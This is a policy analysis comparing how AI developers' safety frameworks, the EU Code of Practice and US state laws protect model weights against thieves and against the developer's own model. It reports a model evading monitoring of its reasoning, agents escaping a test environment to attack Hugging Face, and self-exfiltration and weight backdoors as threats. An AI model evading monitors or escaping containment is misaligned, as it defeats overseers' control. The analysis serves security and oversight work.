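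SL2+ also makes the scale less clear, because it covers insiders and well-resourced criminals, whom RAND assigned to SL3. The two levels differ in the strength of their measures. Google mentions measures to prevent unilateral access, meaning access to the weights by one person acting alone, only at SL3. Under SL2+, an engineer who passed a background check could perhaps still copy the weights without anyone else's approval. RAND's staff and budget figures don't help define SL2+ either, since RAND has no such level.

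### Google's reasons for stopping at each level

For weapons, Google argues that the people who would gain most from the model have few resources and so are unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic argued almost the reverse in 2024, that states were able to steal a model but had little to gain from it. Both arguments assume that the thief is also the user. A criminal gang with no interest in biology could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, and Google warns that a leak could be highly damaging. Google originally made its argument to explain why SL2 was enough, and it kept the wording when it moved to SL2+, even though the wording now reads as an argument against the upgrade.

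For cyberattacks, Google accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want the model, but it expects automated defense and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft. It concludes that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. Defense and adaptation work best if defenders get the model first. Google is trying to arrange this with its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, by releasing it first to vetted cyber defenders in a version without the usual cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). A spy who copied the weights before release would have the head start instead, and if nobody noticed the theft, defenders wouldn't know to hurry.

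Google recommends SL3 for a model that accelerates AI research. It argues against a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone less valuable. This is plausible, but an intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to take the surrounding code, and Google's security levels are about protecting weights.

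Google thinks SL4 is worth its "substantial innovation costs" only for models that can fully automate AI research. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly build far more powerful ones, and there might be no effective defense against those models. Like Anthropic, Google stops at SL4 for such a model, one level below the one RAND sets for defending against states' top-priority operations.

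### What "recommended" commits Google to

If Google required a security level, a model would either have it or put the company in breach. A recommended level is weaker. Google DeepMind describes it as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and the framework lets Google continue developing or releasing a model on any of three grounds:

- Google has applied the recommended level to the weights.
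- Google otherwise judges its security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.
- Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The second ground lets Google use its competitors' security as the benchmark for its own. If a rival protected a similar model only at SL1, Google could in principle do the same and stay within its framework. If every developer adopted this clause, each could cite the others' security to justify its own, and none would have to improve. OpenAI's comparable clause at least requires it to remain more protective than the other developer.

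Google also decides for itself which ground applies. It promises internal reviews and aims to tell government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It doesn't promise to tell the public whether a model has the recommended security level. The frontierrisk review calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

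The conditions have some force because they apply to further development as well as release, so Google can't ignore security just because a model is still internal. Version 3.0 introduced them with "if, for example", which made the three grounds look like examples, but Google deleted "for example" in version 3.1.

Google has also maintained since version 2.0 that its security recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them. Otherwise, it believes they will be "of limited social utility." Anthropic made a similar argument a year later when it moved protection against states into its recommendations to the industry. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also warned that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

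Google removed that warning in version 3.0, which makes the current text somewhat firmer. For SL4, however, Google still emphasizes that the level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole." This could be an appeal to competitors or a condition on Google's own compliance, and the difference would matter a great deal if Google automated its research first.

### Gemini 4 Argon as a worked example

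Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the main finding of Google's safety report on Argon, that Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching three thresholds. Google's framework recommends SL2+ for two of them, the cyber threshold and, for biological information, the weapons threshold.

The third is a lower "tracked" threshold that Google introduced in version 3.1. It concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand its circumstances and get around basic oversight. Google recommends no particular security level for it and asks only that its own staff judge the existing security adequate.

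The framework recommends SL2+ for a model that has reached a threshold, but Google's finding is about approaching one. When a model comes close, the framework calls for more analysis and a response plan, which will usually include the recommended measures. Google could argue that SL2+ isn't yet due for Argon, but waiting for certainty would protect the weights poorly, because nobody can recall them after a theft. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without that certainty, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it.

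The mitigations chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, control of the AI's own behavior, and trusted access. No heading mentions theft of the weights, and the measures Mowshowitz summarizes from the chapter address misuse by customers and the behavior of the model itself. This is weak evidence of an omission, since Google may cover theft under another heading. Mowshowitz also complains that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. That is a fair reason to withhold a network diagram, but a sentence stating the security level, or why Google accepted a lower one, would reveal very little to a thief.

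The same report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google, and finds that people remain involved in the parts being automated. So by Google's own assessment, Argon doesn't require SL3 or SL4 under the framework. The highest level the framework recommends for it is SL2+, which isn't meant to stop a targeted state operation.

Google's framework has only one cyber threshold, so it would still recommend only SL2+ on cyber grounds for a model that could break into well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI has a second cyber threshold, Critical, which it applied to GPT-6 Astra.

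### Levels compared with a list of groups

Google's design shows how protection should grow more clearly than Anthropic's 2024 lists do. Readers can see in advance that automated AI research calls for defense against most ordinary state operations, while Anthropic never turned its outline of ASL-4 into requirements. Google also specifies that when it cites a RAND level, it means the goals and not the lists of measures, which avoids the usual ambiguity in such citations.

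Because Google recommends security levels instead of listing attackers, readers can easily miss who is excluded. Anthropic openly listed state programs that target the company as out of scope. To find the same exclusion in Google's framework, readers have to know that SL2 and SL3 stop short of OC4, or notice the remark about state interest in the cyber threshold. The omission of insiders was even harder to spot, because it depended on a detail of RAND's threat model that Google didn't repeat. Google fixed that omission in 2026 by naming groups of attackers.

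Levels are also harder to apply after a theft. Investigators may be able to tell whether the thief was an employee or a foreign intelligence service, but they will rarely know whether the operation cost $10,000 or $1 million. This hardly matters to Google's compliance for now, because Google hasn't promised to reach the levels, but it would matter if a lawmaker copied the mapping into a binding rule.

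### Coverage of the five test attackers

In one respect, Google addresses attacker E, the AI system that copies itself out, more directly than Anthropic or OpenAI does. In its section on AI research and misalignment, Google DeepMind writes that its security measures "also protect against the risk of the model exfiltrating itself", and it recommends RAND levels for the two research thresholds there. It acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scale for this purpose. But Google DeepMind recommends no level for the stealth threshold, which Argon may be approaching. Google monitors Argon's written reasoning and actions, but according to Mowshowitz, the model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so somewhat worsens its performance on hard tasks.

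The table shows the attackers each recommended level is meant to address, which Google has not promised to stop.

| Test attacker | SL2: misuse thresholds until April 2026 | SL2+: misuse thresholds now | SL3: accelerated AI research | SL4: automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ransomware gang | Only if it is trying its luck | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B. Engineer who sells the weights | Not covered | Covered, with no stated bar on acting alone | Covered, with measures against acting alone | Covered |
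| C. State service running mass phishing | Covered if the effort is small | Covered in practice, since criminals use the same methods | Covered | Covered |
| D. State service targeting the company | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Most standard operations, but not top-priority ones |
| E. The developer's own AI system | Not addressed | Not addressed for misuse thresholds | Addressed in principle | Addressed in principle |

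## Attacker coverage at Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA

Google's framework refers to RAND levels, so readers can look up which attackers each level should stop, while the other large American frameworks mostly give less detail about attackers. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all promise to protect their most capable models from theft, but only xAI and Microsoft name particular kinds of thief.

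The table covers Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from April 2026, xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on June 30, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* from February 2026 (OpenAI later used the same title), and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The entries for Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi company G42 use clauses that METR quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025.

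| Company | Attackers named | Attackers excluded | Assets protected | Threshold that triggers protection | Higher standard promised for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Internal and external threat actors" | None | Weights, against theft and tampering | Baseline for released frontier models; more at High and Critical risk | None specified |
| xAI | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors, other foreseeable actors | None | Weights; reasoning that rivals could use to train a copy | None stated | None; yearly review of the attacker list |
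| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insider threats, at High risk | None by name | Weights, and the infrastructure and systems around them | Baseline for its most advanced models; more at High and Critical risk | A Critical standard, still in development |
| Amazon | "External and internal threats" | None | Weights and safety guardrails | A Critical Capability Threshold, on top of company-wide security | "More advanced security approaches", not described |
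| Nvidia | None | None | Weights | The model shows frontier capabilities before deployment | None |
| G42 | State-sponsored groups, organized crime, terrorists and others, from level 2 | None | Weights and sensitive data; algorithmic secrets at level 3 | Capability thresholds matched to four security levels | Levels 3 and 4, against attempts with state support |

METR collects these clauses under the heading "Model Weight Security", one of nine elements it looks for in each policy. It notes that attackers range from opportunists to top-priority state operations, but it records only whether a policy has such a clause, not how strong an attacker the clause covers. Nvidia's single sentence therefore counts the same as G42's four levels.

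None of the five American companies in the table describes a series of increasingly strong attackers, though Microsoft comes closest. This conflicts with METR's summary, which repeats a finding that each developer commits to stopping "increasingly sophisticated adversaries" as its models become more dangerous. METR made that finding in August 2024, when it had studied only three policies.

### Companies that name attackers

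In December 2025, xAI (2025) claimed that its security was sufficient to prevent theft "by a motivated non-state actor." Six months later it dropped that wording, and it now promises to maintain a "Security Goal", a document identifying the attackers its measures are designed to protect against, including state-sponsored actors. The European Union's code of practice, from which xAI takes its four main risk areas, may have influenced this change.

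xAI's new list of attackers is the widest of the five, but xAI now claims only to design its measures with those attackers in mind, whereas it used to claim that it could stop a narrower group. It doesn't distinguish a state's mass phishing from an operation aimed at xAI, and it doesn't promise to publish the Security Goal. The measures it lists have hardly changed. Both versions mention encrypted weights, access based on job role, and real-time monitoring. The 2026 version adds two outside standards, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-171 (a US standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information). There is little public evidence that xAI built new defenses when it added states to the list.

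Microsoft gives riskier models stronger protection. It tests its most advanced models at least every six months on general skills such as reasoning and software engineering. Every model tested this way gets baseline security. If the results are worrying, Microsoft rates each dangerous capability low, medium, high or critical.

At Microsoft, a High rating requires security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". This is close to SL3 in the RAND report, which Microsoft cites as a source of good practice. It isn't clear whether "most" also applies to insider threats, so the requirement may or may not cover an engineer with unusually wide access.

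For Critical models, Microsoft promises its highest level of security but says the necessary practices need more work and investment. It expects to use tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. Microsoft probably has states in mind, since a company would hardly take these measures against criminals alone, but it doesn't mention states here. It also promises to pause development and deployment if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk. OpenAI also left its Critical standard for later, but Microsoft at least outlined some measures.

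Unlike the American companies, G42 defines its security levels by who might steal the model. At level 2, theft should be "highly unlikely" even by a state-sponsored organization. Taken literally, this intermediate level is more ambitious than anything Anthropic plans for its own weights. Perhaps G42 added states to a list of examples without considering how much a state can spend. Levels 3 and 4 have almost the same wording, and only level 3 mentions algorithmic secrets, which also suggests loose drafting. Still, if a state stole a level 2 model, G42 would have to explain how that happened despite its stated standard.

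Magic, a small American developer, promises to make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors, "and eventually state-level actors", but sets no date.

### Amazon and Nvidia

Amazon adds security measures when a model crosses a Critical Capability Threshold, for example by enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and use a biological weapon. These measures protect the weights and the guardrails, which include filters on users' prompts and the model's answers. Protecting the filters is sensible because an intruder who can switch them off on Amazon's own servers doesn't need to copy the weights to misuse the model.

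Amazon describes its existing security in more detail than most. Staff must log in again at least once a day with a hardware token, some sensitive operations need two people, and the people who run the data centers have no access to the software on the machines. These controls would hinder a dishonest employee, but they are Amazon's ordinary company-wide ones. Amazon says it is developing stronger controls to be ready when models reach its thresholds, but it doesn't describe them or the attackers they should stop.

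A bigger weakness is that Amazon promises only to withhold a model from release until its safeguards are adequate. METR found no condition in Amazon's policy under which it would halt development. Amazon could therefore have a model on its servers that is past the threshold and worth stealing while it is still working on the model's protection.

NVIDIA promises that when a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, it will "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and ensure "rigorous security protocols". It doesn't explain how long "initially" lasts or what makes a protocol rigorous.

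### How Meta ties security to risk

Meta starts from catastrophes, such as a cyberattack with mass casualties, and works out scenarios that could lead to them. A model is High risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios. It is Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if the model would be essential to a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk of the planned release.

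Meta begins its cybersecurity testing with simple hacking challenges. If a model solves at least 75 percent of any category when allowed ten attempts at each challenge, Meta provisionally rates it High until harder tests are finished. This is a good rule for security too, because developers shouldn't wait for the final result before protecting a model.

For a High model, Meta promises stricter controls on access to the weights and protection against tampering and exfiltration. For a Critical model, senior staff oversee the access controls, but Meta promises to prevent theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable." Meta therefore qualifies its promise more heavily for the more dangerous model. The exception for technical feasibility is understandable, since nobody can promise to stop every state, but the commercial exception is harder to defend because it allows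 cost to limit the protection of Meta's most dangerous models.

Meta writes that the restrictions a Critical model needs are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because many people have to work with the weights. In 2025, its policy was to stop developing such a model. In 2026, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", which lets work continue if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

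In the 2025 and 2026 versions of its policy, Meta writes that it has considered "both state and non-state actors". It is referring to actors who might use a model to cause harm, and it doesn't say whether its security should stop them from stealing one. Meta clearly regards theft as a route to catastrophe, though, because its definition of Critical risk for chemical and biological weapons includes scenarios in which somebody exfiltrates the weights.

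### From open Llama to closed Muse

Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone could download them. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break with Llama, though Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include new open models.

Meta published its revised framework alongside Muse Spark and described it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The framework adds tampering to the threats Meta guards against, but it is less specific than before about access to weights. In 2025, Meta let only a core research team access High models and only a small number of experts access Critical ones. It now promises "heightened access controls" for both.

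Meta's move to closed models means that it has to protect their weights for as long as the models are dangerous, rather than only until it publishes them. Its other safeguards for a closed model depend on this protection.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated the model High before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Someone who stole the weights could escape those safeguards, so the lower rating holds only while the weights are not stolen.

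Meta partly recognizes this, because it takes security against unauthorized access into account when it tests a closed model's safeguards. But it assumes that attackers reach a closed model through the normal interface. It considers attackers who can train the model further only for open models and for services that let customers retrain a model. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could also train it further, so Meta could use its open-model test to estimate how bad such a theft would be, but it doesn't promise to.

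### What an open-weight developer still has to protect

Once a developer has published a model's weights, theft is no longer a concern, because ransomware gangs and intelligence services alike can download them. RAND's scale doesn't help at that point, and *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, sets open weights aside as "a whole other situation." The main safeguard for open weights is the developer's decision about whether to publish them.

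A thief who copies a model before publication can take the decision about whether to release it away from the developer. Meta might find in its final tests that a model is too dangerous to publish, but withholding it would do little good if someone had already copied it. The FAR.AI speaker notes that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which are harder to guard than a data center.

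Some test versions of Meta's models should never leave the company, even if the finished model will be public. Meta may train versions that don't refuse any request. If it is considering an open release, it also trains the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable others could make it. A thief who took one of these versions would avoid the work of training it, and might get something more dangerous than the published model.

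Tampering is a separate danger, and publishing the weights makes it worse. An intruder could alter the weights before release to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input, and Meta would then distribute the altered model to everyone who downloaded it. After publication, someone could also pass off a modified file as the original, so developers need to give users a way to check that a file is genuine.

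Planning to release a model openly weakens the case for defending it against theft by states, since they can soon download it for free. The case for defending it against sabotage remains, because a state may have a very good reason to sabotage a model that its rivals will use. Meta says that security for models of moderate or lower risk depends on how it plans to deploy them. That makes sense for keeping a model secret, but an open model needs protection from tampering whatever its risk rating.

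### Checking compliance when a company doesn't name attackers

Microsoft has promised measures against insider threats and makes no exception for insiders recruited by a state. If a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer who then copied the weights of a High-risk model, outside observers could fairly ask Microsoft why its measures failed. Meta and Amazon also refer to internal threats, but neither indicates how capable an insider its controls should stop. After a similar theft, either company could answer that it had controls in place, and observers would have no agreed standard for calling them too weak.

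A company that doesn't mention an attacker can still be well defended against it. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, run cloud services for very demanding customers, including governments, and may resist spies better than some developers that discuss them openly.

But a company that names no attackers can weaken its security goals without outsiders noticing. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had narrowed its promise about insiders in 2025 because they had a written list to compare. Amazon could stop preparing for state attackers without changing its framework.

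Meta promises that its reports on new models will include an overview of how it protects the weights against external and internal threats. Outsiders can check whether each report contains this overview, and Meta could use it to state which attackers it has planned for.

### Coverage of the five test attackers

None of these companies lists its own AI system among the attackers its security should stop. Meta comes closest, describing a model that exfiltrates itself by exploiting security flaws. But Meta classes this as an emerging threat that it can't yet test for well enough, so its risk thresholds don't include it. Microsoft tracks loss of control as a dangerous capability, and the bandwidth limits it expects to use for Critical models would also restrict a model trying to exfiltrate itself.

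| Test attacker | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon | Nvidia | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ransomware gang | Covered as an external actor | Named | Named at High, for "most" groups | Covered in general terms | Unnamed; general security | Named from level 2 |
| B. Engineer who sells the weights | Covered as an internal actor | Named | Named at High | Covered in general terms | Unnamed; access limited to essential staff | Covered from level 2 as a malicious individual |
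| C. State service running mass phishing | Not excluded | Named | Unnamed; measures against criminals apply | Not excluded | Not excluded | Named from level 2 |
| D. State service targeting the company | Not excluded; no stated level of protection | Named; no stated level of protection | Only a recruited insider at High; Critical standard unfinished | Not excluded; no stated level of protection | Not excluded; no stated level of protection | Covered from level 2 on a literal reading |
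| E. The developer's own AI system | Emerging threat, outside the thresholds | Tests agents in sandboxes; no measure specific to weights | Loss of control tracked; no measure specific to weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in its security clause | Not mentioned in its security levels |

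## The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models from cyberattacks, and developers can't change this requirement at will as they can their own safety frameworks. The Act doesn't specify which attackers they must stop. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap by requiring each developer that signs to choose the attackers it will defend against and report its choice to the regulator.

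### From adequate protection to a stated goal

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Models with systemic risk are those so capable that they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. "Adequate" cybersecurity could mean enough to keep out criminals or enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

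*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to comply with Article 55. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote its chapter on safety and security for an expected 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

The Commission promises companies that sign the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), but following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act. Developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

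Signatories promise to keep the risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release at an acceptable level. They must protect a model throughout its development and use, until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The Code exempts a model if someone has published the weights of a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model, but it makes less sense for tampering, because a backdoor in the weaker model could still harm its users.

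### Whether "other expected threat actors" includes states

Measure 6.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, is the main provision on attackers. A signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its security measures should stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". In setting the goal, it must consider at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

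The clause probably includes states, though it doesn't name them. It names insiders and non-state outsiders, so states are the main group left for its last phrase to cover. The phrase could also refer to the developer's own AI system, but elsewhere the Code treats models as a kind of insider. The phrase would therefore have almost no purpose if it excluded states.

The word "expected" gives developers some discretion over which attackers they must defend against. A small company could plausibly claim that it doesn't expect a foreign intelligence service to attack it. OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly claim this, since the US government had briefed leading developers on this kind of theft by 2023.

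A bigger problem is that the clause doesn't specify how strong a state attack the developer must plan for. A signatory could include mass phishing by a state but exclude operations aimed at the company, as Anthropic did in 2024, and argue that it had followed the wording.

The link to capabilities could make that harder to justify. A model that can find zero-day vulnerabilities is more valuable to an intelligence service, so a developer that expects to build one should prepare for more capable attackers before it finishes training. But the developer of a weaker model could argue, as Anthropic did, that states would gain little by stealing it.

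That argument is less persuasive under the Code than under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. The Code requires signatories to assess cyber offense for every model it covers, including whether the model would significantly increase the damage attackers can do. Those attackers would include state hackers using a stolen model.

Signatories must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for security measures that fail, before they continue to develop, sell or use a model. A company therefore can't comply just by choosing an easy security goal and meeting it. If the risk from theft by a state is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it before proceeding. But the company also writes the criteria for what is acceptable, so how strict the requirement is depends largely on whether the regulator challenges them.

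### Earlier drafts and RAND's SL3

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, focused more on results and less on detailed rules, and dropped key performance indicators, according to LexisNexis (2025). It may still have set a minimum security level. A METR template for company frameworks calls for measures that meet at least RAND's SL3 goals, with higher requirements for riskier models. METR (2025) also published a version based on the final Code and mentioned an older one based on the third draft.

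The SL3 wording probably comes from that older version, which suggests that the third draft set SL3 as the minimum. This evidence is indirect because METR doesn't claim that its templates follow the Code exactly. In the final Code, RAND's report is only an example of guidance that a developer can compare its measures with.

It isn't clear who argued for or against SL3 in particular. The drafters took comments through a survey, working groups and workshops for AI developers. Lobbyists complained in their submissions that the drafts were too prescriptive and would lock in safety and security practices that were changing quickly. They were objecting to the rules on systemic risk in general, but the same objection would apply to a fixed security level.

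The objection has some merit, since a list of measures from 2024 could become outdated. But the drafters could have required SL3's goal without requiring RAND's list.

The Code sets no minimum capability for "non-state external threats", so one signatory might plan for a lone hacker and another for a well-funded criminal group. The appropriate security measures depend on the goal a signatory specifies (ALLAI, 2025), so a developer can lighten its own duties by setting a low goal.

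The final wording has one advantage over an SL3 floor because it prompts companies to consider state attackers. SL3 doesn't aim to stop targeted state operations, and companies might have treated that minimum as all they had to do. The best rule would probably have combined a floor for criminals and insiders with a duty to consider states. The drafters recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, so the Commission could still add a floor.

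### Controls on insiders and on models that copy themselves

The Code sets some minimum requirements whatever goal a company chooses. An appendix lists security objectives and a measure for achieving each one. Signatories can substitute a different measure if it achieves the same objective and they justify the change to the regulator.

| Danger | Measure listed in the Code |
|---|---|
| Someone takes a job in order to steal the weights | Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to the weights |
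| Staff miss signs of a dishonest colleague | Training on how to recognize and report insider threats |
| An insider or a hijacked account misuses its access | Limits on how many people have less protected access to the weights |
| Someone copies the weights without permission | A register of all stored copies, and alerts if anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| A model copies itself out | Sandboxes, such as virtual machines and isolated code execution |
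| Someone sabotages a model's training | Checks of the training data for signs of tampering |
| The controls on insiders don't work | Periodic tests of staff integrity |

These measures cover both an engineer who sells the weights and one who works for a foreign state, because the Code makes no exception for privileged or state-backed insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded both kinds of insider from the attackers its ASL-3 standard covers. But the Code's appendix doesn't require a second person to approve access to the weights. Background checks also do little about an engineer who becomes dishonest or is approached by a spy after being hired.

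The Code counts an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's systems, or that commits sabotage, as an insider threat. It requires signatories to take security measures against such behavior, whereas most company frameworks treat it as a capability to test for or a risk to monitor.

Sandboxing, the measure the Code lists for keeping a model contained, may be too weak for the newest models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A company's measures have to meet the Security Goal, so a company that relied on an ordinary sandbox for a model with strong hacking skills could still fall short of the Code. The Code also suggests limiting the rate of output from software that can access the weights, which could slow a model that tried to copy itself.

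### Who signed and what they chose

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

xAI's framework from June 2026 uses the Code's term "Security Goal" and includes state-sponsored actors in it. So at least one signatory reads the Code as covering states, although xAI leaves open how strong a state attack its security should withstand.

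OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't name states. The company may have chosen a narrower goal than xAI, or it may give the details only to the regulator.

Signatories must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, describing their security goal, their security measures and how the measures meet the goal. They can redact the report only where national security law requires it. An American company might therefore have to withhold classified information about foreign spies, which could be the best evidence of which states to expect attacks from.

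The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is needed to reduce risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office can compare all the signatories' goals and question a company whose goal is much weaker than the rest, but outsiders usually can't make that comparison.

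### The Commission's requests since August 2026

Article 55 took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it for another year. For models released before the article took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

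Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler infers that the office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. If he is right, even a developer that refused to sign may have to explain which attackers its security should stop.

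In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the security questions were meant to find out how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. Her mention of AI systems suggests that the Commission takes self-copying models as seriously as the Code does. She didn't say whether the people included foreign spies.

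The Commission did not send the security questions to every developer of an advanced model, because it was already in close contact with some of them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes separate requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests.

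By then the Commission was also asking about the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. It sent the companies requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

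Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act regulates models on the European market, while one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased. The Code's security commitment covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law.

In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions while it was still analyzing replies to its first requests. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports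 that it also asked how the companies had changed their security practices in response to the incidents. Virkkunen said that the Commission could open investigations later.

The Commission's public statements have understandably focused on models that escape after the summer's attacks. Outsiders don't know whether it has asked any company to justify leaving out targeted state operations. Asking this would test the Security Goal much better than asking for a list of security measures, because almost any large company can produce one.

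The Commission may also struggle to check the answers. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit. In November, advocacy groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, pointing out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test models, but those tests won't show whether a spy could steal the model.

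### Coverage of the five test attackers

| Test attacker | Article 55 of the AI Act | Security Goal under the Code | Relevant measures listed in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ransomware gang | Not named, but any adequate protection should cover it | Must be included as a non-state external threat | Multi-factor authentication, software updates, intrusion detection |
| B. Engineer who sells the weights | Not named | Must be included as an insider | Background checks, copying alerts and access limits, but no two-person approval |
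| C. State service running mass phishing | Not named, but ordinary security should cover it | Included if the developer expects it | Email filtering and the measures against A |
| D. State service targeting the company | Depends on what "adequate" means | A recruited engineer counts as an insider; an outside attack is included if expected, with no stated level of protection | General measures, encryption, outside security reviews where appropriate |
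| E. The developer's own AI system | Not named | Treated as an insider threat | Sandboxes and limits on output |

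## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The European Code lets developers choose which attackers to defend against, but they have to report the choice to a regulator. Laws passed in California, New York and Illinois require less. Each makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework, explain in it how they protect their weights, and follow it. None of the three laws specifies a kind of attacker or a minimum level of security. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers take sophisticated attackers into account, but it did not become law.

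### SB 1047 and "advanced persistent threats"

SB 1047 mainly covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to set up "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required these protections to suit the model's risks, including those "from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors."

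The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can attack in several ways, including "cyber, physical, and deception". The definition doesn't mention governments, but intelligence services fit it better than almost anyone else. It is also broad enough to cover both forms of test attacker D, the government service that builds a new exploit chain or recruits an engineer. The clause is therefore the clearest attempt by an American state to legally require developers to defend against government attackers.

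The bill required only reasonable and appropriate protections, so a developer could have lost its weights to a spy without violating it. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models. It would have helped a defendant if no company had defended against government attackers, but the bill made none of these factors conclusive. Google's framework is more lenient, since matching other developers can be enough.

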